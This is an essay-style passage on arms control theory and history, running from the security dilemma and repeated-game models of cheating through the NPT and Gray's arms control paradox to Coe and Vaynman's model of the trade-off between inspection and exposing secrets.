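| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides have vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | Rivals alarm each other, but both can be fairly safe. Both have well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Aggression is possible, but there is warning. Both rely on submarines that the other can hunt down. | Doubly stable. Both rely on submarines that the other cannot find. |

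Before 1914, Europe's generals believed they were in something close to the first world. They were wrong about the technology, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks governments would have followed different policies if they had understood this.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive." A missile shield can be offensive, because a country that could protect its cities could attack without fearing retaliation. Submarine-launched missiles aimed at cities were largely defensive in the 1970s, because they were too inaccurate to destroy most military targets and so were mainly useful for striking back. This was part of the case for the ABM Treaty, which restricted missile shields.

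Weapons cannot always be sorted in this way. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis answers that an imprecise boundary can still be useful, because forts plainly differ from heavy mobile guns. He also concedes that treaties banning weapons suited to attack have been rare, and gives only the Washington naval agreements and the ABM Treaty as examples. Either governments do not always want their rivals to be safe, or they cannot agree on which weapons threaten them.

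Jervis argues that even when technology is unhelpful, governments can use inspection to get warning of trouble. They can also divide a large bargain into small steps. A country then loses little if its rival cheats at any one step, and the rival gives up all the later steps for a small gain.

### Restraint as self-help

The political scientist Charles Glaser used these points to argue against pessimistic realists from their own premises. In "Realists as Optimists" (1994–95), he accepts that states live under anarchy, cannot be sure of one another's motives and must look after themselves, but denies that they should therefore usually compete. He develops the same position at length in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010).

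A self-interested country chooses whatever policy makes it most secure, and an arms race is risky. The country may lose the race, or finish it with forces that make both sides quicker to attack. If it does not know who would win, it may reasonably prefer an agreement that leaves neither side ahead. A build-up will also increase the fear of a rival that was arming because it was afraid. By contrast, a country that gives up weapons an aggressor would want to keep offers some evidence that it is not an aggressor.

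This view advises states on when to compete as much as on when to cooperate. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser judges an arms buildup by whether it is a state's best way to achieve security, and finds that sometimes it is. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser distinguishes greedy states, which others should deter, from insecure states, which are driven by a fear that deterrence may worsen. This advice is most useful when a government knows which kind of rival it faces, but governments often do not know.

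Mearsheimer (2011) replied in *Realists as Idealists* that Glaser's theory tells states how they should behave because it cannot explain how they have behaved. Glaser thinks that great powers have often been reckless. The first state to take his advice will therefore be surrounded by states that have not. That state might be safer if it gained as much power as it could, and Mearsheimer thinks it should even consider a preventive war against a rising rival. He also doubts two of Glaser's premises, that the balance between offence and defence is a useful concept and that states can meaningfully signal their intentions.

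Going first is a serious problem for a country that disarms alone in the hope that others will follow. It matters less under a treaty with inspections, in which both sides disarm together and either can stop if the other does. The rival needs only enough judgment to see that breaking this particular agreement would leave it worse off.

### How long cheating can go unnoticed

That last condition can be worked out exactly in a simple model. A Prisoner's Dilemma can end in cooperation if the same two rivals play it repeatedly, because a country that cheats today may lose the benefits of restraint for years.

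Let *R* be each side's payoff per period from mutual restraint, *T* a country's payoff per period while it cheats undetected, and *P* each side's payoff per period in an open arms race, with *T* > *R* > *P*. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a government values the next period compared with this one. Cheating goes unnoticed for *n* periods, after which the victim also arms and the race lasts forever.

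1. Keeping the agreement is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating brings *T* for *n* periods and *P* from then on, which adds up to [*T*(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ*P*]/(1 − δ).
3. Restraint is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T*(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ*P*.
4. Rearranging gives the condition **δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)**.

If *R* = 3, *P* = 1, δ = 0.9 and *T* = 5, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the agreement holds if cheating is detected within six periods. Raising *T* to 20 raises the right-hand side to 17/19, or about 0.89, so the agreement holds only if cheating is detected within one period. Above *T* = 21, the agreement fails even with a one-period lag.

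The longest lag the agreement can tolerate also depends on how much governments care about the future:

| Weight on the next period (δ) | *T* = 5 | *T* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 periods | None |
| 0.90 | 6 periods | 1 period |
| 0.95 | 13 periods | 2 periods |

Monitoring therefore has to expose cheating before the gains outweigh the loss of the agreement, but it does not have to make cheating impossible. Vaynman notes that more intrusive checks are more likely to detect a violation and detect it faster, but they also cost money and can expose military secrets.

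The condition describes only the temptation to cheat and leaves out what the victim suffers during those *n* periods. The fear of being cheated can also prevent a deal, and Jervis considers this fear the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A government that a single violation could ruin will refuse even an agreement that a sensible rival would keep, if it thinks its rival may be foolish or may soon have a new leader.

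The model also assumes that the game continues after cheating is discovered. Suppose the cheater has some chance of winning outright and collecting 5 in every later period. With *T* = 5 and the other numbers as before, a one-in-four chance cuts the longest tolerable detection lag from six periods to three. At one in two, no detection is fast enough to deter cheating, because even after discovery the cheater can expect to do as well as if it had complied. Some people expect a lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage of this kind.

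Real governments also misread what they see. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985) considers rivals who misrepresent their plans, have poor intelligence, misinterpret each other or cannot fully control their own forces. If a false alarm has a 5 per cent chance of ending the agreement in each period, the agreement will last twenty periods on average even if nobody cheats. A government can guard against this by responding mildly to a first suspicious sign, but then it also punishes real cheating less, so the commissions in which the parties can query each other's behaviour are useful.

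### Binding everyone else

Two rivals may find it easier to restrain other countries than themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main example. By the mid-1960s neither superpower wanted nuclear weapons to spread, and the Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep them from West Germany. An American plan for a nuclear fleet that NATO allies would own and crew together held up the talks, because Moscow saw it as a way of giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons. After Washington dropped the plan, the two governments moved quickly, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva.

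The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article I forbids these states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other countries make them. Article II bans all other members from acquiring them, and Article III requires those members to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

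Andrew Coe and Vaynman explain the arrangement in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) as collusion between the superpowers, like two large firms agreeing to keep newcomers out of a market. Each superpower was better off if nobody else had the bomb, but each could be tempted to overlook the programme of a useful friend. If one did, the other would have less reason to hold its own friends back. This is again a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side disciplines its own camp as long as the other does. Clear rules help because they make it easier to see who has broken the bargain.

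The superpowers acted this way several times. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work on nuclear weapons. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Washington and Moscow formed a group with five other governments to control nuclear exports. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the site, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place there.

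The superpowers set the bargain aside when another goal mattered more to them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance, so it resumed large-scale aid in the early 1980s although it knew Pakistan was working on a bomb. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared in 1963, when he spoke of fifteen to twenty-five by the 1970s. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since many countries never seriously wanted a bomb and others relied on a superpower's protection.

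Gavin argues that stability between the superpowers and non-proliferation can work against each other. If the United States accepts that Soviet missiles can always destroy its cities, its allies may doubt that it would risk those cities to defend them, and may want nuclear weapons of their own.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that bitter rivals can keep a legal bargain for decades. It is weaker evidence that they will limit their own forces. The superpowers gave up the option of giving nuclear weapons to their allies, which was a real concession, but they kept every warhead they had and could build more. They could also pressure the countries they were restraining more easily than they could pressure each other.

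### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Some cooperation requires almost no sacrifice. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officials in Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline. It was a teletype rather than a telephone, with a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. It proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship.

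American and Soviet warships followed each other closely in the 1960s, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, required both navies to keep clear of each other's formations, to stop simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other's ships, and to signal their manoeuvres. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or where they could sail.

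Serious incidents became less common, and the two fleets largely kept to the rules when they crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. But the rules could not resolve political disputes. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right of foreign warships to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

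The repeated-game condition helps explain why such agreements last. A captain who breaks the rules gains little, so *T* is barely above *R*. With *T* = 3.2 and the other numbers unchanged, the agreement would survive even if violations went unnoticed for 22 periods, whereas a near-collision is noticed at once. The success of the two agreements is therefore weak evidence about missile treaties, where a cheat might gain much more.

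### The problem of relative gains

All of this assumes that a state judges an agreement by what it gets for itself. Waltz and Mearsheimer object that it must also watch what its rival gets. Jervis argues that a state benefits when cooperation becomes more attractive to its rival, but he concedes in a footnote that this assumes the rival will not become powerful enough to be a greater threat.

The model can include concern about relative gains. Suppose each state adds to its payoff a fraction *k* of its lead over its rival, or subtracts the same fraction of its rival's lead. An agreement that gives both sides 3 is still worth 3 to each, because neither leads. But cheating becomes more attractive. If a successful cheat gets 5 while its victim gets 0, and *k* is a half, the cheat values the result at 7.5. The longest tolerable lag then falls from six periods to three, or to two if *k* is 1.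 This concern makes an equal agreement harder to keep, but does not rule it out.

Concern about relative gains is a greater obstacle to unequal agreements than to equal ones. Suppose a treaty gives one side 4 and the other 2, while an arms race would give each of them 1. Both gain from the treaty in absolute terms. But if *k*, the weight a state puts on the gap between its payoff and its rival's, is above a half, the side that gets 2 would prefer the arms race. The rivals would then have to find more even terms or add a concession on some other matter.

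The size of *k* depends on what a state can do with a lead. Robert Powell showed in 1991, with a formal model, that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. The gains matter when one side could use them to win a war with acceptable losses, and they matter much less when fighting would be too destructive. Powell's argument is the best reply to the objection, and it fits nuclear weapons fairly well, since a few more missiles change little once each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

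Jervis saw a weak point in this reply. If leaders believe that having more missiles will make the other side back down, the numbers will affect a crisis even if they would make no difference in a war. American politics in 1972 suggests that such beliefs were common. The SALT I Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and the Nixon administration defended it by pointing to the American lead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Congress approved the agreement, but it also passed an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson urging that no future treaty leave the United States with lower levels of strategic forces than the Soviet Union.

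Equal ceilings can make this kind of worry manageable. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the US–Soviet nuclear competition, which produced a good deal of negotiated restraint, with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, which produced no arms diplomacy. It tests, among other explanations, whether the rivals thought of military strength in terms of equivalence. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually did, and SALT II gave them equal limits. But it took them seven years to get from the first agreement to the second, and they spent much of that time deciding which weapons should count.

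## The view that arms control fails when it is most needed

Colin Gray, a British strategist who influenced US defence policy for decades, thought that disputes over which weapons to count came from a deeper problem. He argued that the hostility that makes two countries need an agreement also stops them from reaching a useful one. He made this case most fully in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992).

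### Gray's paradox

Gray held that governments arm for political reasons. They have quarrels, some of them centuries old, and each has a strategic culture, meaning habits of thought about force that come from its history. Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, explains how Gray got from there to his conclusion. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Two countries need arms control if each fears what the other might do with its weapons.
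2. They have this fear because their political aims conflict.
3. While their aims conflict, each wants the weapons that serve its aims, so it will refuse serious limits or evade them.
4. If the conflict ends, they can easily agree on limits, but by then the limits matter much less.

Gray concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant". He called this the arms control paradox and thought almost all of the twentieth century's experience confirmed it. He also described the paradox as a matter of degree, with countries losing interest in restraint as they become more willing to fight each other.

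Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, applies the paradox to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. The United States neither wants nor needs arms control with Britain or France. It might well want limits on Russian and Chinese forces, but Trachtenberg thinks both countries are building those forces to overturn the international order that the United States wants to keep stable. He favours talking to them, but expects the talks to reveal more disagreements than they settle.

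Gray also denied that negotiating about weapons could make enemies friendlier. Harold Brown, the US Defense Secretary when Carter signed SALT II, later came to a similar view. He said the political relationship had driven the success or failure of arms control much more than the other way around.

Gray's dismissal of controls on supply is harder to defend. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), he compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a Roman emperor's ban, in 455, on exporting weapons to the barbarians. He calls such measures mere inconveniences to a government that wants the bomb. That was true of North Korea, but South Korea and Taiwan stopped work on nuclear weapons under American pressure.

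### What high compliance can hide

An obvious reply to Gray is that states usually keep the treaties they sign, a point several scholars of international law and politics emphasized in the early 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, for example, blamed most violations on vague wording, governments' limited capacity and unexpected social or economic changes. They recommended consultation and technical help, and saw little use for punishment.

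Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that it proves much. They imagine a school board member who attends fifteen concerts in a district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent and fifteen in one that has not. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose which treaties to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken.

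To judge a treaty, then, one has to know its depth, which is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. For a limit on weapons, this comes to:

**depth = weapons the state would have had without the treaty − weapons the treaty allows**

Nobody can observe the first quantity. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from either the situation when the parties signed or the rate of change before then.

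The two methods can give very different answers. The SALT I Interim Agreement's freeze on launchers for land-based missiles required the United States to give up nothing, since it was not building any. The Soviet Union could finish those it had started, so by the first method it gave up almost nothing either. By the second method, if the Soviet Union would otherwise have added 200 launchers a year, the freeze prevented 1,000 over the agreement's five years. If the Soviet building programme was about to end anyway, the freeze prevented none.

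Downs and colleagues consider both SALT agreements shallow, mainly because they left so much else unrestricted, and the later treaties deeper.

| Agreement | What it required | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | No new launchers for land-based long-range missiles beyond those under construction | More submarine-launched missiles, and better missiles of every kind |
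| SALT II (1979) | Fewer launchers and bombers | 40 per cent more land-based missiles with several warheads by 1985, and 50 to 70 per cent more nuclear weapons in total |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate or shorter range | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
| START I (1991) | About 30 per cent fewer missiles and bombers, and 40 per cent fewer warheads | Some weapons that the counting rules left out |

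Even the depth of the INF Treaty and START I is uncertain. Measuring it requires assuming that, without the treaties, the Soviet Union would have gone on building weapons as before, but its political system was changing quickly and then disappeared. Downs and colleagues liken this to judging NATO's influence on Germany by comparison with Germany's behavior during the Second World War.

They also argue that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if the victim of cheating retaliates for two periods, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If arms treaties work the same way, we can learn little from rivals' compliance with easy limits about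 how they would behave under hard ones.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supports this view. Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan broke the rules systematically and often secretly. Its cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit, by relying on another clause that allowed extra weight for protection.

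### Whether democracies overlook violations

The National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank where Trachtenberg and Payne also work, renewed Gray's case in August 2026. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, accuses democratic governments of ignoring cheating to protect the arms control process. Leaders who believe that negotiation itself improves relations will want to keep it going even when a particular agreement is working badly. A president who has celebrated a treaty also has a personal stake in it and does not want to tell voters that they have become less safe. Officials therefore play down violations and treat those who complain as alarmists, while an authoritarian rival keeps breaking the rules.

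Dodge recommends that every American negotiating team have a "red team" of critics to look for these mistakes. She also wants less ceremony around signatures, and wants the administration to tell Congress in advance how it would respond to likely violations.

Some evidence supports the charge. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's naval violations and that domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about. But Trachtenberg points out that the first Trump administration responded to Russian violations by leaving both the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. A quiet response can also be sensible, since retaliating over a small or doubtful breach may destroy an agreement that is still worth having.

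Dodge's complaint also conflicts with half of Gray's paradox. She argues that treaties have held back American weapons programmes while adversaries continued theirs. If so, those treaties were deep for the United States, whatever they were for its rivals, and can hardly have been unimportant. Her objection is really that they were unequal, and better terms, closer monitoring or a quicker response to cheating might correct that.

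### Arms control for advantage

Trachtenberg writes that American officials sought stability through the ABM Treaty while the Soviet Union sought a one-sided advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows from the Nixon administration's records that some of its officials wanted an advantage too. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

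Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. They proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed such defences on either side because they thought them destabilising. Congress changed the Pentagon's calculation in August 1969, when the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break the tie.

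Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would probably pay for only two missile-defence sites, so they began to favour a treaty holding the Soviet Union to the same number. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow accepted at once. That summer Congress seemed more willing to pay for sites that protected missile fields, and the Pentagon changed its mind again. In 1971 it demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later lowered the demand to two for one, but the Soviet delegation insisted on equality. The Pentagon then proposed allowing the United States thousands of short-range interceptors around its missile silos while still limiting the Soviet Union to its single site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would never accept unequal terms and settled on two sites each.

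The Pentagon still got much of what it wanted from the treaty. The United States could continue testing missile defences, even though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. It could also research more exotic technologies and withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. The treaty set the immediate limits sought by officials who feared missile defences, while leaving supporters time to improve the technology until Congress might pay for it.

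This weakens the third step of Gray's argument, because rivals with conflicting aims can sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes several ways this can happen. One government may trick the other, or a politically weak leader may need a success. Each side may also gain in a different area. In 1922, for instance, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet, but a ban on new American fortifications in the western Pacific made it stronger close to home. Or each side may expect to gain on the other over time.

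The ABM Treaty also shows that how much a treaty constrains its members can change. In 1972 it blocked few American missile defences that Congress would have funded. By 2001 it blocked defences that the George W. Bush administration planned to build, and the United States soon withdrew.

### Agreements in uncertain times

Gray's paradox implies that rivals should reach agreements once their relations have clearly improved. Vaynman argues that they often do so earlier, when political change in one country makes the other less sure what to expect. A new leader or serious unrest may or may not change the country's foreign policy, and Vaynman thinks this uncertainty can make an agreement worth trying.

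She argues that countries can reach a formal agreement by two paths. Countries that trust each other can restrain themselves informally and avoid the costs of monitoring. If one of them becomes less predictable, the other may hedge by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Countries that expect each other to cheat will normally sign nothing. If one of them starts to doubt that its rival is certain to cheat, it may risk an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

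An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a country and having no agreement is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the country loses 16 without monitoring, 10 with light monitoring and 2 with intensive monitoring. Light monitoring itself lowers the country's payoff by 1, and intensive monitoring lowers it by 3.5.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
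|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 | Informal restraint |
| 25% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 50% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | Intensively monitored agreement |
| 90% | −13.4 | −9.0 | −4.3 | No agreement |

With these numbers, intensive monitoring makes an agreement worthwhile as long as the chance of cheating is below about 54 per cent, so a country can rationally sign even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely to cheat than not.

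Vaynman first tested the theory in a 2014 dissertation, using data on all agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other factors. Whether monitoring was light or intensive depended on the countries' past relations. Even so, agreements are rare. In the book, Vaynman counts roughly 225 since 1713, or about seven a decade. Leadership changes and unrest occur every year, so most do not lead to an agreement.

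The INF Treaty is her main example of the risky path. On 10 September 1987 President Reagan met his advisers in Miami to discuss unsettled issues, above all how to verify the treaty. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. Soviet advisers also had reasons to wonder about Reagan. In late 1986 they had studied his falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's midterm losses. The two governments signed the treaty on 8 December 1987 and agreed to station inspectors at each other's missile plants.

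Vaynman also examines agreements between other rivals. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, after changes of government in both countries. In February 1999 they signed the Lahore Declaration and promised to notify each other of missile tests, an arrangement she treats as a hedge. Egypt and Israel chose a riskier agreement after their 1973 war. In 1977 food riots broke out in Egypt, and an election brought Menachem Begin to power in Israel. The two countries' 1979 peace treaty returned the Sinai peninsula to Egypt, restricted the forces there and provided for outside observers.

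These findings weaken Gray's argument less than they seem to. The count of 225 includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between countries that got along fairly well. Vaynman also studies when governments sign agreements, not whether the agreements do any good, so a shallow treaty counts as much as a deep one. A country whose estimate of the risk of cheating falls from 90 to 50 per cent has become more hopeful as well as less certain, and Gray could call that the beginning of a thaw. Vaynman would answer that governments cannot tell at the time whether a thaw has begun, and that they need not wait to find out.

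Nelson uses the phrase "arms control paradox" to mean almost the opposite of what Vaynman claims. She argues that growing uncertainty makes agreements more necessary but also much harder to reach. The two may be describing different kinds of uncertainty. Nelson is concerned with fast-changing technology, private developers and a larger number of countries, which make it harder to decide what to limit and who must sign. These problems don't come from doubt about a rival's intentions, so a new leader in Moscow or Beijing would not solve them.

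### How much of the paradox survives

Cold War arms control agreements clustered in calmer periods. Between 1963 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union joined eleven of the main agreements. Eight came during the détente of 1969 to 1979 or after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, although those years make up only about two-fifths of the Cold War. None dates from the eight and a half years between SALT II and the INF Treaty. Jervis, who disagreed with Gray about much else, attributed the great progress of the late 1980s more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to new technology, clever ideas or shifts in the balance of power.

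This evidence is partly circular, since the treaties are part of the reason historians call the early 1970s a time of détente. Those years were also tense. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships used, and less than three weeks later he signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow.

Some agreements also closely follow dangerous crises. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the hotline less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and their governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, just over nine months after the crisis. India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration nine months after their 1998 nuclear tests.

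In Jervis's account of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy was by the end less afraid of Khrushchev's intentions than of a mistake by somebody lower down. A local Soviet officer had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba against Moscow's wishes. The crisis made it clear that both sides shared an interest in avoiding an unwanted war, as Schelling and Halperin had described. Gray leaves out this shared interest in the second step of his argument because he assumes that danger comes only from conflicting aims, not from accidents or misjudgements.

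The absolute form of the paradox is therefore wrong, because hostile states can reach agreements, and a crisis sometimes helps them do so. The claim would also be almost impossible to test if its defenders could dismiss every successful treaty as trivial or as proof that relations had already improved. A fair test has to use evidence from before the treaty to judge how hostile the states were and what military plans they had.

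Gray's more moderate claim, that hostility makes serious restraint less likely, holds up much better. The agreements that followed the crises of 1962 and 1998 required little. The Limited Test Ban Treaty let both superpowers continue testing underground, and the Lahore Declaration did not prevent fighting at Kargil, in Kashmir, a few months later. The deepest US–Soviet agreements came when Soviet policy was changing. The Egyptian–Israeli treaty required much more of two recent enemies, but it also settled their main territorial dispute, as Gray would have expected. The INF Treaty is the hardest case to reconcile with his claim, because each government accepted deep limits while still doubting the other's intentions.

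The weakest part of the paradox is the claim that countries on good terms do not need arms control. Good relations may not last, and inspections are easier to arrange while they do. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, when they were trying to repair their relationship, and American inspectors were still visiting Russian missile bases almost six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

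## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

A government has little reason to cheat if its rival will find out in time to respond. In principle, any government could give its rival that assurance by letting foreign inspectors go anywhere. Very few have done so, even when they were complying, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base.

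In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. They point out that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by negotiating. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a country can make its own arming visible if it wants to. They set out to explain why countries seldom do.

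### A model of inspection

In their model, two states, A and B, bargain over something they both want, which is worth 1 in each period. B may arm, and A may monitor B. Each period goes like this:

1. A makes B an offer or takes costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to cooperative monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to costly conflict.
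3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend *k* on arming. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and B then reveals its new strength in order to demand more.
4. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. B can try again in the next period.

A's satellites and spies give it some chance of detecting an attempt even if B stays closed, and inspections raise that chance. An appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and monitor, with similar results.

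A deal without inspections is possible if B would rather keep it than arm in secret. Coe and Vaynman show that this requires:

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*]**

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. *W* is what B can expect once it has armed, and *V* is what it can expect if the deal collapses before then. B gets the difference only if the attempt succeeds, and not until the next period, so the model multiplies it by λ and by δ, the weight both states put on the next period. B also has to pay *k*.

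The left-hand side is what B risks by arming. *S* is the total value the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if its arming succeeds, because A then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The probability that B loses the reward is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ).

Suppose δ is 0.95, *k* is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. All present and future benefits are then worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Without a deal, A would get 11, B would get 5, and conflict would destroy the remaining 4, so *S* is 4 and *V* is 5. If arming would raise B's value to 17, *W* − *V* is 12.

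1. The temptation is −0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.64.
2. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 4 = 0.38 + 3.42τ.
3. The deal holds if τ is at least 0.26/3.42, or about 0.08.

If B can arm faster, so that λ is 0.3, and *S* and *V* are held fixed for illustration, the temptation rises to 2.92 and the expected loss becomes 1.14 + 2.66τ. τ must then be at least about 0.67, which means A has to catch about two out of three attempts, whereas in the first case it could miss most of them.

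Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is easiest to meet for large weapons that take years to build, such as warships. The requirement also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating successfully. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance less.

If A's own satellites and spies fall short, B has to admit inspectors, and the deal must then also meet a security requirement. A must not learn so much that it would rather use the information than keep the agreement. Let *W*ₐ be what A can expect from conflict while B is open to inspection. The requirement is:

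**1 + δ*W*ₐ − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

In words, the deal must be worth enough to match both A's best alternative, which is to exploit what it has learned, and B's, which is to shut the inspectors out and arm openly. With the same numbers as before, the two requirements give these limits:

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Lowest detection probability that deters cheating (τ) | Most that A may expect from conflict (*W*ₐ) |
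|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 14.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 13.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 11.9 |

Faster arming therefore makes a deal harder, because A needs to see more and B can safely reveal less. A could already expect 11 without a deal, so in the last row inspections may improve its prospects by only 0.9.

If inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, B would lose nothing by admitting more of them and could raise τ as high as necessary. With perfect monitoring, A would notice any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Neither side would be worse off militarily, and both would avoid the costs of arming and conflict. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

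This conclusion assumes that periods are short enough for A to see what B is doing before B gets far. In the example, once λ passes about 0.38, even certain detection does not deter B. If one breakout attempt might produce a decisive lead before the other side can react, breakout can therefore prevent a deal even when neither side worries about espionage.

### Battleships, aircraft and armies

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in the interwar years, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990. Together, the arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

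The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. In 1932 the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. It thought spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but would readily notice a large one. Japan's oversized cruiser *Atago* suggests the Admiralty was too confident, at least about ships smaller than battleships.

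Governments also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription gave France trained mechanics whom the air force could call up in an emergency. Outsiders could not easily distinguish civilian from military strength without inspections, which the Allies had used for this purpose in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. France insisted on inspections in any wider agreement.

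Britain refused to accept inspections. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level". Ministers feared that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to defend it against a German attack. American officials did not want inspections to reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

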